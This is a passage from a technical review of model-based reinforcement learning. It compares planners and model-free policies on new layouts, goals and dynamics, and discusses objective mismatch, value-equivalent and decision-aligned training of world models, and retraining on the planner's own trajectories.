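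To test agents on new layouts, Hamrick and colleagues trained them on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and then placed them in new mazes, some from the training distribution and some from a different one. With the learned model, the score rose very slightly as search increased to 125 simulated steps per decision, then dropped sharply with more search. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate in longer rollouts.

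Searching with the game's true simulator instead of the learned model helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the score levelled off far below what an agent reaches by training on the new mazes directly, which suggests that errors in the learned model were not the only problem. With 3,125 simulated steps, the score began to fall even though the simulator's predictions were all correct.

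The remaining errors came from the value function and the policy. A tree search cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it uses the learned value function to estimate the value of the states where it stops. In an unfamiliar maze, those estimates can be wrong. Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level instead of following the learned policy. The agent's score collapsed with any amount of search, even when it used the true simulator. Breadth-first search reaches states that the agent's policy would rarely visit, where the value function is least reliable, and then picks the highest value it finds.

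These results limit the case for planners in new layouts. Correct dynamics are not enough if the planner also depends on a learned estimate of how good the final state is. A planner with a goal image depends in the same way on the latent distance to the goal. Hamrick and colleagues also point out that if the value function and policy generalize to new layouts, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model there.

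*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a model-free agent that shared MuZero's code, network architecture and way of reusing past experience. The model-free agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. Both agents trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games at the hard setting, for 30 million frames per game, and then played unseen levels. New Procgen levels can differ in background as well as layout, so the test combines two kinds of change.

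| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predicted latent states | 0.64 |

The maximum score is 1. The second agent in the table learned a five-step model like MuZero's but did not plan with it. Learning the model improved the agent's internal representation enough to account for 0.09 of MuZero's 0.14-point advantage over plain Q-learning. The other 0.05 came from using the model to choose actions and to improve the policy and value function during training. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two uses.

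The last three agents had an additional loss that trained the model to predict more of the environment, either the next images, which later frame could follow from the current one, or the agent's own future latent states. These losses raised the score by as much as 0.14 points, the same gain as the whole step from Q-learning to MuZero. Anand and colleagues examined what the networks had stored and found that plain MuZero often failed to represent where characters and enemies would be a few steps ahead. The benefit of the extra losses depended on varied training data. They barely helped with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more.

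The table shows each agent's absolute score rather than its drop from its own training score, so part of MuZero's advantage may come from learning these games better. Anand and colleagues checked for this among the MuZero agents by comparing those with equal training performance. The agents with the additional losses still generally did better on new levels.

A model-free agent with a suitable network can also cope well with new layouts. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a policy on Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had a memory laid out like the game board and updated it several times before each move. It had no explicit world model or search procedure, but after a billion training steps it solved 99% of unseen levels. When they reran I2A, an agent that feeds simulated futures into its policy, it solved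 84%.

Guez and colleagues trained a model-free policy on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels with seven. Its performance fell by 3.5%, whereas the original I2A work reported a fall of 34% in the same setup. The performance of a smaller version of the model-free network fell by 18.5%, so the network's size and structure explain a good part of the difference.

The policy also improved when Guez and colleagues forced it to wait for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, which left the board unchanged but let the network keep computing. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. An agent with a model-free design can thus behave somewhat like a planner, and a policy with enough internal computation may provide some of the benefits people expect from search.

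A tree search guided by a small version of the network still solved more of the hardest levels than the best policy did. The search solved 94% in 10 hours, while the policy solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The policy's computation at test time therefore did not fully replace search, though this comparison measures the ability to solve hard puzzles rather than robustness to change.

### New goals and new reward functions

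In ML-1, part of the Meta-World robot benchmark, the task stays the same and only the goal changes. Anand and colleagues found that MuZero, which plans, and the model-free Q-learning agent both reached perfect or nearly perfect scores on unseen goals, so neither had a measurable advantage in final performance. MuZero learned a little more steadily and from less data.

In ML-10 and ML-45, the agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then faced entirely different ones, such as pushing an object after learning to pick things up.

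| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| ML-10, training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| ML-10, new tasks | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| ML-45, new tasks | 10.8% | 17.7% |

MuZero did better than the Q-learning agent on the new tasks in both cases, but both agents lost most of their performance. In ML-45, MuZero lost 59.5 points and kept 23% of its score, while the Q-learning agent lost 45.1 points and kept 19%. The planner therefore looks less robust if judged only by points lost, but more robust if judged by final score.

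This is an unfavourable test of what a planner can reuse, because MuZero still scores its plans with the reward predictor it learned from the old tasks. Anand and colleagues also suspect that the training data covered too little of what the new tasks require, and that learning from task-specific rewards made the model represent mainly the features that mattered for the old tasks. The additional prediction losses that helped so much on Procgen did not reliably help here. Adding image reconstruction changed MuZero's score on new tasks by less than 2 points in either direction.

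The more natural test would give the new reward function to the planner and, for fairness, compare the planner with a policy that takes a description of the reward as an input. None of these studies makes that comparison in an otherwise unchanged environment, so the advantage of planners for new rewards so far rests only on the argument about reuse.

### Changed dynamics

The simulated box-pushing test by Suliga and colleagues cannot show whether the planner or the model-free policy does better, because the hidden weight reduced both to 0%.

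Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) provide more informative data in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They tested planners and policies on the same six simulated tasks while varying properties such as mass, length and damping. They drew these properties from a set range during training, then tested the agents on moderate and extreme values outside that range. The agents received the state directly as numbers, so an image encoder could not have caused any difference in their results.

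The strongest standard planner in most of the tasks was PE-TS, which plans with an ensemble of probabilistic models. It used CEM and replanned at every step. The model-free policies used PPO, a common algorithm. The table gives each agent's average return on the training range and the share of that return it kept outside the range. The sixth task, Pendulum, is omitted because its returns are negative, which would make a share meaningless.

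| Task | PE-TS, training | Kept, moderate | Kept, extreme | PPO, training | Kept, moderate | Kept, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 194 | 88% | 74% | 200 | 100% | 94% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,347 | 46% | 33% | 2,043 | 40% | 28% |
| Ant | 1,183 | 91% | 72% | 212 | 71% | 55% |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | 1,847 | 104% | 66% | 2,060 | 59% | 38% |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,340 | 57% | 60% | 7,686 | 49% | 36% |

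The planner kept a larger share of its return than the PPO policy did on the four walking robots, but the policy kept more on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The policy had reached CartPole's maximum return of 200 in training, so it could get somewhat worse at balancing before its score fell.

These shares are only a rough comparison. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of PPO's return under moderate changes was 554 over five runs, more than two thirds of the average, so the difference between 46% and 40% is not meaningful. On SlimHumanoid, PPO kept a smaller share of its return than the planner, but its return of 2,752 under extreme changes was still twice the planner's return in training. On Pendulum, PPO lost less than the planner but started from a much worse score.

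The planners had the true reward function and the policies did not. Lee and colleagues also designed their experiments to compare planners with other planners and policies with other policies, in separate tables. So although the results are evidence against the claim that planners are always more fragile under new dynamics, they do not establish that planners are more robust.

Their own method brings the two kinds of agent closer to equal terms. An additional network, the context encoder, turns the last $K$ transitions into a vector $z_t$ that should capture the current dynamics. If the robot has accelerated less than usual for the force applied, for example, the vector can reflect that its body is heavier. Lee and colleagues train the encoder together with a forward model $f$, which predicts the next state, and a backward model $b$, which recovers the previous one. The loss over the next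 $M$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1} \Big[\log f(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, z_t) + \beta \log b(s_i \mid s_{i+1}, a_i, z_t)\Big]$$

All predictions in the sum use the same vector, so training tends to make it encode properties that stay constant over several steps, such as mass, instead of momentary details. The backward predictions should make it harder for the encoder to specialize in the forward dynamics of the training data. At test time, the vector changes with experience but the networks' parameters do not, so the agent remains zero-shot.

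Adding the vector to PE-TS raised its return on HalfCheetah under moderate changes from 2,020 to 7,087. Giving the vector to a PPO policy as an extra input raised its return in the same setting from 808 to 1,224. With the vector, the planner kept 86% of its training return and the policy kept 46%.

On Ant, the policy instead kept more of its training return, with 85% under moderate changes and 74% under extreme ones, while the planner with the vector kept 74% and 42%. Without the vector, the planner had kept 72% under extreme changes. But its training return more than doubled with the vector, so its actual return under extreme changes rose from 857 to 1,201, compared with 199 for the policy.

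Information about the current dynamics can matter more than the kind of agent. Under extreme changes on Pendulum, plain PPO scored −1,357, PPO with a short history of transitions scored −488, and PPO with information from a brief initial probe of the environment scored −257. The best planner, which had the context vector, scored −968. Either the planner or the policy could therefore have scored higher in a comparison that gave the history to only one of them. Tests that add random noise to the transitions also include model-free policies, trained with CQL and EDAC, but their main subject is training against a worst-case model.

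## Training the world model for the decisions it serves

For most of the planners compared so far, researchers trained the world model to predict accurately and then held it fixed during planning. This optimizes the model for accuracy when the goal is good decisions, a gap known as objective mismatch. Joint training tries to close the gap by letting the quality of the decisions influence the model's parameters.

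Suppose a planner has to choose between two plans that are worth 10 and 9, and can use either of two models.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Mean squared error | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 9 | | |
| Model A | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.36 | Plan 2 |
| Model B | 15 | 14 | 25 | Plan 1 |

Model A has a far lower squared error, but it leads the planner to choose the worse plan. Model B overrates both plans by 5, which doesn't affect the choice. A perfect model would not have this problem, but the mismatch matters when a model must make some errors because it is too small, has too little data or is used in a changed environment. The training loss then determines which errors remain.

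### Lower prediction error without better plans

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name. They describe the usual procedure as two separate optimizations:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

When the world model is trained separately from the planner, training fits the model's parameters $\theta$ to recorded transitions without using reward. The planner then chooses actions with the fitted model and does not affect $\theta$.

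Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah to test how far a model's predictive accuracy diverges from the reward a CEM planner earns with it. On data from expert trajectories, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but this relationship broke down on data that covered more of the state space. As the CartPole models trained, reward peaked at a very different time from when validation error was lowest.

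They also took a CartPole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that accurate models can be bad for planning, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

Wang compared models that ordinary training produced. In the simulation of a robot avoiding partly observed obstacles, he kept the planner and the training data the same and changed only the type of model.

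| Model | Squared error, 10 steps ahead | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics equations with a learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Fully learned model | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The fully learned model had twice the error of the recurrent one, yet the three single models planned about equally well. Wang's equivalence test over 200 episodes supported the conclusion that any two of the three differ by less than 1 point of reward. This is stronger evidence than the absence of a significant difference, but the 1-point margin is about a quarter of the typical range of rewards, so smaller differences may exist. The ensemble had lower error than the fully learned model but planned significantly worse. Wang notes that accuracy and planning performance correlate in fully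 observable tasks with smooth dynamics.

### Errors that change the planner's choice

A better measure than average error would count only the errors that can change the planner's choice. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, propose one called the decision-relevant residual (DRR). Let $c_k$ be the true latent cost of candidate plan $k$ and $\hat{c}_k$ the predicted cost. Since only the order of the costs matters to the planner, the DRR is the error that remains after the most favourable shift and positive rescaling of the predicted costs:

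$$\mathrm{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\; \max_k \,\lvert a\hat{c}_k + b - c_k \rvert$$

It limits how much the planner can lose by trusting the model. Write $u_k = a\hat{c}_k + b - c_k$ for the remaining error of plan $k$. The planner picks the plan $j$ with the lowest predicted cost, so $a\hat{c}_j + b$ is no higher than the same quantity for the truly best plan $k^*$. In other words, $c_j + u_j \le c_{k^*} + u_{k^*}$, which gives

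$$c_j - c_{k^*} \le u_{k^*} - u_j \le 2\,\mathrm{DRR}$$

In the example with two plans, subtracting 5 from model B's predictions makes them exactly right, so its DRR is 0. No positive rescaling can put model A's predictions in the right order. The best adjustment shrinks both toward 9.5, leaving an error of 0.5 on each plan. Model A's DRR is therefore 0.5 and the bound is 1, which equals the loss from choosing the wrong plan.

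Lu and colleagues tested whether the DRR predicts which improvements in accuracy help planning. They took released versions of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, covering five tasks, and trained them further with three different recipes, for 18 combinations. At each test state, they fixed a set of 128 of CEM's final candidate plans and ran each one in the simulator. They then used each model to choose among these same plans, so that differences in the planner's search could not make one model look better than another.

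Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations, but the choices improved very unevenly. Two combinations show the contrast:

| | DINO-WM on Push-T | LeWorldModel on OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared prediction error | 23% | 23% |
| Reduction in DRR | 19% | 3% |
| Share of the gap to the best choices closed | 57% | 8% |

The gap in the last row is the difference between the plans the original model chose and those the same cost function would choose from the true outcomes. The 8% is too small to distinguish from zero. Across all combinations, the reduction in DRR had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error. Squared error therefore has some predictive value, but much of the error is irrelevant to the choice. In the original models, 35% to 83% of the variance in the cost errors came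 from a shift that was the same for all candidates at a state.

The DRR requires the true outcomes of many plans, so a planner cannot compute it while acting. To reduce it indirectly, Lu and colleagues introduce decision-aligned selection, in which several separately trained copies of a model score each candidate. Each copy's costs are first standardized to mean zero and standard deviation 1, giving a score $s_m(k)$ for copy $m$. The planner then minimizes

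$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m(k) + \beta\,\mathrm{std}_m\big[s_m(k)\big]$$

The first term averages out errors that differ between copies, and the second penalizes candidates on which the copies disagree. With three copies and $\beta = 1$, this method chose better plans than a single copy in 12 of the 18 combinations. When LeWorldModel's plans were carried out on Push-T, the method succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for single copies and 89.3% for one copy with three times as many candidates. The average gain was smaller, at 0.5 percentage points, over nine comparisons that Lu and colleagues had specified in advance.

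Decision-aligned selection changes how the planner uses the models but not how they are trained, so it is not joint training. None of these tests changed the environment. A change might cause errors that averaging cannot remove. For example, if all three copies learned that the block slides easily, they will all overestimate how far it moves on a rougher surface.

### Value-equivalent losses

One way to train a model for decisions is to require correct values instead of correct states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this requirement with the Bellman operator, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

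$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

A learned model has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, with predicted rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. To apply the definition, one first chooses which policies $\Pi$ and which value functions $\mathcal{V}$ matter. The model is value equivalent to the environment for that choice if the two operators always agree, so that $\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$ whichever of these policies and functions one picks. The corresponding loss adds up the squared differences:

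$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \sum_{s} \big(\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v(s)\big)^2$$

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to room X, worth 4, or room Y, worth 6. A model that always predicts room Z, worth 5, gives the action the right value even though it predicts the wrong room every time. Such a value-equivalent model can be much simpler than the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model class is too limited to represent the environment fully, maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model in that class.

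The choice of $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ determines how much freedom the model has. A grid with 100 cells and four actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. If the model must give the right values for four policies, each always moving in a different direction, and for ten independent functions, a bound derived by Grimm and colleagues limits it to 36,000 degrees of freedom. With 100 independent functions, it has none, and only the true model meets the requirement. Grimm and colleagues compare value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood models in ordinary tasks, without changing the environment after training.

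MuZero applies a related idea on a large scale. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced it, describes the agent as free to invent whatever internal dynamics make its planning most accurate. As He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain, training rolls the model out for $K$ steps along a recorded episode and adds three losses at each step:

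$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \big(\ell^{\text{reward}}_k + \ell^{\text{policy}}_k + \ell^{\text{value}}_k\big)$$

The reward target is the reward the agent actually received. The policy target is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each action. The value target combines $n$ real rewards with the search's estimate of what follows:

$$v_t^{\text{target}} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n v_{t+n}^{\text{search}}$$

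No term in MuZero's loss compares a predicted state with a real one, and two of the three targets come from the planner's search. According to He and colleagues, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that keeping a simplified version of this loss small limits the model's error in the values of a chosen set of policies.

TD-MPC2 likewise trains its model to predict rewards and values, with value targets that depend on its current policy, and adds a loss on the predicted latent state. It still had a success rate of only 12% on Push-T, where it had to learn from expert recordings alone.

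The original MuZero results measure performance in the board games and Atari games the agent was trained on. Later tests used new mazes and Procgen levels, but they compared MuZero with model-free agents and other versions of MuZero. To isolate the effect of joint training, a test would have to compare MuZero with the same tree search using a model trained only to predict the environment accurately.

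### Differentiating through the planner

Another way is to adjust each of the model's parameters according to how it affects the agent's reward. This requires differentiating the planner's decision with respect to those parameters. CEM has no useful derivative, because a slight change in the predicted costs usually leaves the same 30 candidates as elites. Some researchers replace the choice of elites with a smooth approximation. Others use controllers whose solution satisfies equations they can differentiate. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues judged that such methods solved the mismatch in theory but had proved hard to scale to complex systems.

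Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoid differentiating through each step of the planning computation. Their method, optimal model design (OMD), uses the condition that the final result satisfies. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the optimal action values $Q^*$ solve the Bellman equation of that model. These values determine the policy, and the policy determines the expected return $J$ in the real environment. The chain rule gives

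$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Q^*} \cdot \frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is the difficult one. If the Bellman equation is written as $f(\theta, Q^*) = 0$, the implicit function theorem gives

$$\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

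For example, a model with one state, one action and a predicted reward of $\theta$ at every step has the Bellman equation $Q - \theta - \gamma Q = 0$. The derivative of the left side is $1 - \gamma$ with respect to $Q$ and $-1$ with respect to $\theta$, so the solution $Q^*$ satisfies $\partial Q^*/\partial\theta = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, raising the predicted reward by 0.1 raises the value by 1. The calculation needs only the solution, no matter how many iterations it took to find.

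For larger problems, OMD uses approximations. A neural network learns action values from the model's predicted transitions. OMD then measures how much these values violate the Bellman equation on real transitions, and changes the model in the direction that would reduce the violation. Nikishin and colleagues replaced the inverse matrix in the formula with the identity matrix, and found no benefit from using the inverse. The resulting agent acts directly from its learned values, so it does background planning, and its results may not carry over to an agent that searches at decision time.

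Nikishin and colleagues tested OMD with misspecified models, which cannot represent the true environment. On CartPole, they shrank the model's hidden layers, in the extreme case to a single unit. OMD still earned higher returns than an agent trained by maximum likelihood. In one run with a single hidden unit, it reached the maximum return of 500, although the model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. OMD's models had a larger squared prediction error than a randomly initialized model.

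In another test, the state included random numbers unrelated to the task. OMD performed better with these distractors than maximum likelihood did. An agent that used the value-equivalent loss with a fixed set of policies and functions failed with even one distractor, so the two decision-based losses are not interchangeable.

The distractors were present during both training and testing, so these experiments show that OMD makes good use of a limited model but don't test whether it can handle an unexpected change. Nikishin and colleagues conjecture that a model that ignores irrelevant parts of the state might transfer zero-shot to tasks with the same dynamics.

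The theoretical bound on OMD's value error grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the bound for maximum likelihood grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and 10,000. However, they multiply different errors. OMD's is an error in the predicted value of a single step, and since values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the maximum reward, this error can itself include the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. OMD's smaller factor is therefore an advantage only if training makes this error small.

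### One objective for the model and the policy

The model and the policy can also optimize the same quantity. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive one that is never higher than the logarithm of the true expected return. If $p$ is the real transition function, $q$ the learned one and all rewards are positive, then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde{r}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

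where the modified reward is

$$\tilde{r}(s, a, s') = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{r(s, a)}{1-\gamma} + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{q(s' \mid s, a)}$$

The right side of the inequality uses only rollouts of the learned model. A policy that scores well on it must also do well in the real environment, because the ratio of $p$ to $q$ penalizes transitions that the model predicts too often. For example, if a transition has probability 0.1 in reality and 0.5 in the model, the penalty is $\log 0.2 = -1.6$.

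The agent does not know $p$, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier $C$ to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. For an ideal classifier, the ratio $C/(1-C)$ equals $p/q$. In the example, the classifier would give the transition a probability of 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of being real, and 0.17/0.83 is again 0.2. Training alternates between the two components. The policy maximizes the modified reward in the model's rollouts, and the model maximizes

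$$V(s_{t+1}) + \log\frac{C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})}{1 - C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})}$$

The first term rewards predictions of valuable states, and the second rewards predictions that the classifier cannot distinguish from real transitions. The first term makes the model optimistic when the environment is random. In the idealized analysis, the model multiplies the real probability of each trajectory by its return, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two trajectories are equally likely in reality and have returns of 1 and 3, the model predicts them with probabilities of 25% and 75%. Adversarial methods instead train the model to lower the policy's return.

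In a gridworld with obstacles, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same predictions for every cell in a 3 by 3 block, so it could not represent the obstacles accurately. The method still reached the goal because the classifier penalized routes through blocks where the model was wrong. Without the classifier term, the policy ran into a wall and failed. The term clearly helped when the model was misspecified, but the classifier had learned about the model's errors from transitions in the same environment. It would have no information about errors that first appear at test time.

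They also changed the goal. In a different, random gridworld, they learned dynamics for one goal, used them to train new action values for three other goals, and compared the results with training on the true dynamics. The results differed little for two of the goals. The third required a route around the same wall as the original goal, and only the optimistic model led to a solution. The agent reused the model without updating it but learned new action values for each goal, so this was not a zero-shot test of the whole agent. The experiment also did not include a difficult goal for which the model's learned optimism would mislead the agent.

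On robot tasks, the classifier term discouraged exploration and lowered performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward. Without it, the policy and the model no longer optimized the same objective, and the guarantee no longer applied. The tests of this version measured ordinary performance. On three locomotion tasks, it did about as well as MBPO, a standard method that trains a policy with a maximum-likelihood model, and on four tasks with a robotic hand, it did better.

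The model's optimism could be a problem for a decision-time planner. In one task, the learned model predicted that a puck would move toward the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. This prediction may help a policy discover what to do during training, when real experience can later correct it. But a planner that searched the same model without the classifier penalty might wait for the puck to arrive.

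### When a change calls for a new policy

The main objection to decision-based training is that a model fitted to one policy's decisions may be inaccurate for other policies. Training for accuracy penalizes errors on all recorded transitions, whether or not they affect the current task. A decision-based loss ignores errors that don't matter for the policies and values used in training. If the environment changes so that a different policy is best, those errors may start to matter.

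In the earlier example, an action leads to room X or room Y, worth 4 and 6, and the model always predicts room Z, worth 5. If a new goal makes X worth 0, Y worth 10 and Z worth 2, the action is still worth 5 on average, but the planner values it at 2 because the model still predicts Z. If another action always leads to a state worth 3, the planner takes that action and loses 2 points on average. With a model that had learned the actual probabilities of reaching X and Y, the planner would have chosen correctly without further training.

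Lambert and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when they tried to reduce objective mismatch. They weighted each transition by $c\,e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from an expert's trajectory. The planner then needed less data to learn CartPole. But when all the training data came from points too close to the expert's trajectory, performance declined, because the planner sometimes strayed into states where the model was unreliable.

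He et al. examined how well MuZero's model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land safely, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the sum of discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions from a given state with the sum the environment gave.

The model's predictions were accurate for one or two steps but became worse over longer horizons, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also worse for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. If a model underestimates a better policy's value, searching deeper in that model won't help the agent find the policy.

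He and colleagues then tested planning directly. They call the learned policy $\pi$ that guides MuZero's tree search the policy prior. At each state $z$ in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits and $c$ is about 1.25. After 50 visits to a state, an untried action with a prior probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 4.4, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.09. The search therefore rarely tries actions that the agent would have considered unlikely before searching.

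To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the learned value estimates at the end of each branch with random rollouts in the model. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

With the policy prior restored, planning improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it did not beat the prior. Measurements on Cart Pole suggest that the prior helps by keeping the search closer to the agent's usual actions, where the model's value predictions were more accurate.

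The learned value function was the likely cause of failure in the breadth-first search that Hamrick and colleagues tested. Jinke He and colleagues removed the value function from their search, so their result suggests that the model itself was at fault. However, part of the failure may come from the length of their rollouts, which ran up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, while training had rolled the model out for only 10 and 5 steps, respectively.

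These experiments took place in unchanged environments, but they suggest a dilemma for an agent that needs a new policy. If the old policy guides the search, the planner stays where its model is most accurate and may never evaluate the plan the agent now needs. Searching without that guidance may reach the plan but misestimate its value, and may also turn up many bad plans whose value the model overestimates.

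The seriousness of the dilemma depends on the change. Recolouring the block in Push-T does not change which pushes are right, so the agent does not need a new policy. A model trained for decisions might even have an advantage, since colour is irrelevant to value. But if the block was the same colour in every training image, the loss did not train the model to ignore colour. Moving a door, by contrast, makes many of the old decisions wrong, and the planner then depends on predictions that the old policy did not need.

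### Restoring general accuracy

The usual reply is to add a prediction loss to the decision-based one, so that the model also has to represent things that do not affect current decisions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The theory of value equivalence explains why this should help. If a function equals 1 in one cell of a grid and 0 everywhere else, its expected value after an action is the probability of moving to that cell. A model that has the right rewards and is value equivalent for one such function per cell, under policies that cover every action, must therefore predict every transition probability correctly. Accurate prediction is the special case of value equivalence in which $\mathcal{V}$ covers every function. Adding a prediction loss, or training on many different goals, moves the model toward that case.

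Adding a prediction loss leaves the model less capacity for the current task. OMD could solve CartPole with a single hidden unit because it didn't need to predict the cart's velocity. A prediction loss would have forced it to use some of that unit's capacity for the velocity, as the maximum-likelihood model did. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance, and the best value depends on how far future tasks will differ from the training task, which the designer may not know.

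The best evidence for the reply comes from Anand and colleagues. They found that adding self-supervised losses to MuZero substantially raised its scores on new Procgen levels but did not reliably help on new Meta-World tasks. The paper by He and colleagues does not test MuZero with added losses and offers only the hypothesis that losses with a richer training signal generalize better when data are scarce.

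Even a perfect model of the training environment is wrong once the dynamics change. In terms of the extended simulation lemma, decision-based training makes the model's original error $e$ less harmful, and adding prediction losses can reduce $e$, but neither affects the distance $d$ between the old and new environments. If a hidden weight moves a box's centre of mass, a model trained only on the unweighted box will mispredict how the box moves when pushed, whichever loss was used.

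## Training the world model on the planner's own trajectories

A different loss changes which of the world model's errors training penalizes, but it adds no data about the actions the planner chooses. Expert recordings contain few of the unusual plans that a search finds, so nothing in training corrects the model's predictions for them. The most direct remedy is to let the planner act in the environment and train the model on the resulting trajectories.

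### The retraining loop

The basic procedure repeats four steps:

1. Plan with the current world model.
2. Execute the plan in the environment or in a simulator.
3. Add the observed transitions to the training data.
4. Retrain the model and plan again.

The earlier example of model exploitation shows why this works. With errors of standard deviation 0.6, about five of the 100 worthless unfamiliar plans score above 1, the value of the familiar plan. The planner executes the highest-scoring one and gets nothing. Retraining lowers that plan's score to 0, so the planner tries the next one. After about five rounds, no unfamiliar plan scores above 1, and the planner chooses the familiar one. Most of the other unfamiliar plans still have wrong scores, but those scores are too low to affect the choice.

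Five plans picked at random would have included none of the overrated ones 78% of the time. The search favours plans that the model overrates, so it finds them quickly. For the same reason, the loop is poor at correcting underestimates. If the model underrates a good plan, the planner doesn't execute it, so the data never include its actual outcome.

*Dataset aggregation* (DAgger), a method from imitation learning, uses a similar loop. A policy trained only on recordings of an expert eventually makes a small mistake and reaches a state the expert never visited, where it is likely to make another. DAgger runs the policy, has the expert label each state it reached with the correct action, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compares the two loops. For a world model, the simulator replaces the expert and supplies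 the correct next state instead of the correct action. These labels need no human effort, but the agent has to execute bad plans to get them, which can be expensive on a real robot.

### Online and Adversarial World Modeling

The paper tests two ways to retrain DINO-WM for gradient-based planning. Both update only the predictor and keep the pretrained image encoder frozen.

Online World Modeling is the loop described above. The algorithm takes the first and last states of a recorded segment as start and goal, and a gradient-based planner finds actions that should connect them. The simulator executes these actions from the recorded start. Encoding the states that result gives a corrected trajectory, in which each planned action is followed by the latent state it actually led to. This trajectory joins the training data. The loss is still the ordinary prediction loss, but the planner now determines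 which transitions it covers.

This took 6,000 simulator rollouts for Push-T, 500 for PointMaze and 1,920 for Wall, where the agent must go through a door into another room. At 25 environment steps per rollout, Push-T needed 150,000 steps. The simulator also has to start from any recorded state, which is hard to arrange with a real robot.

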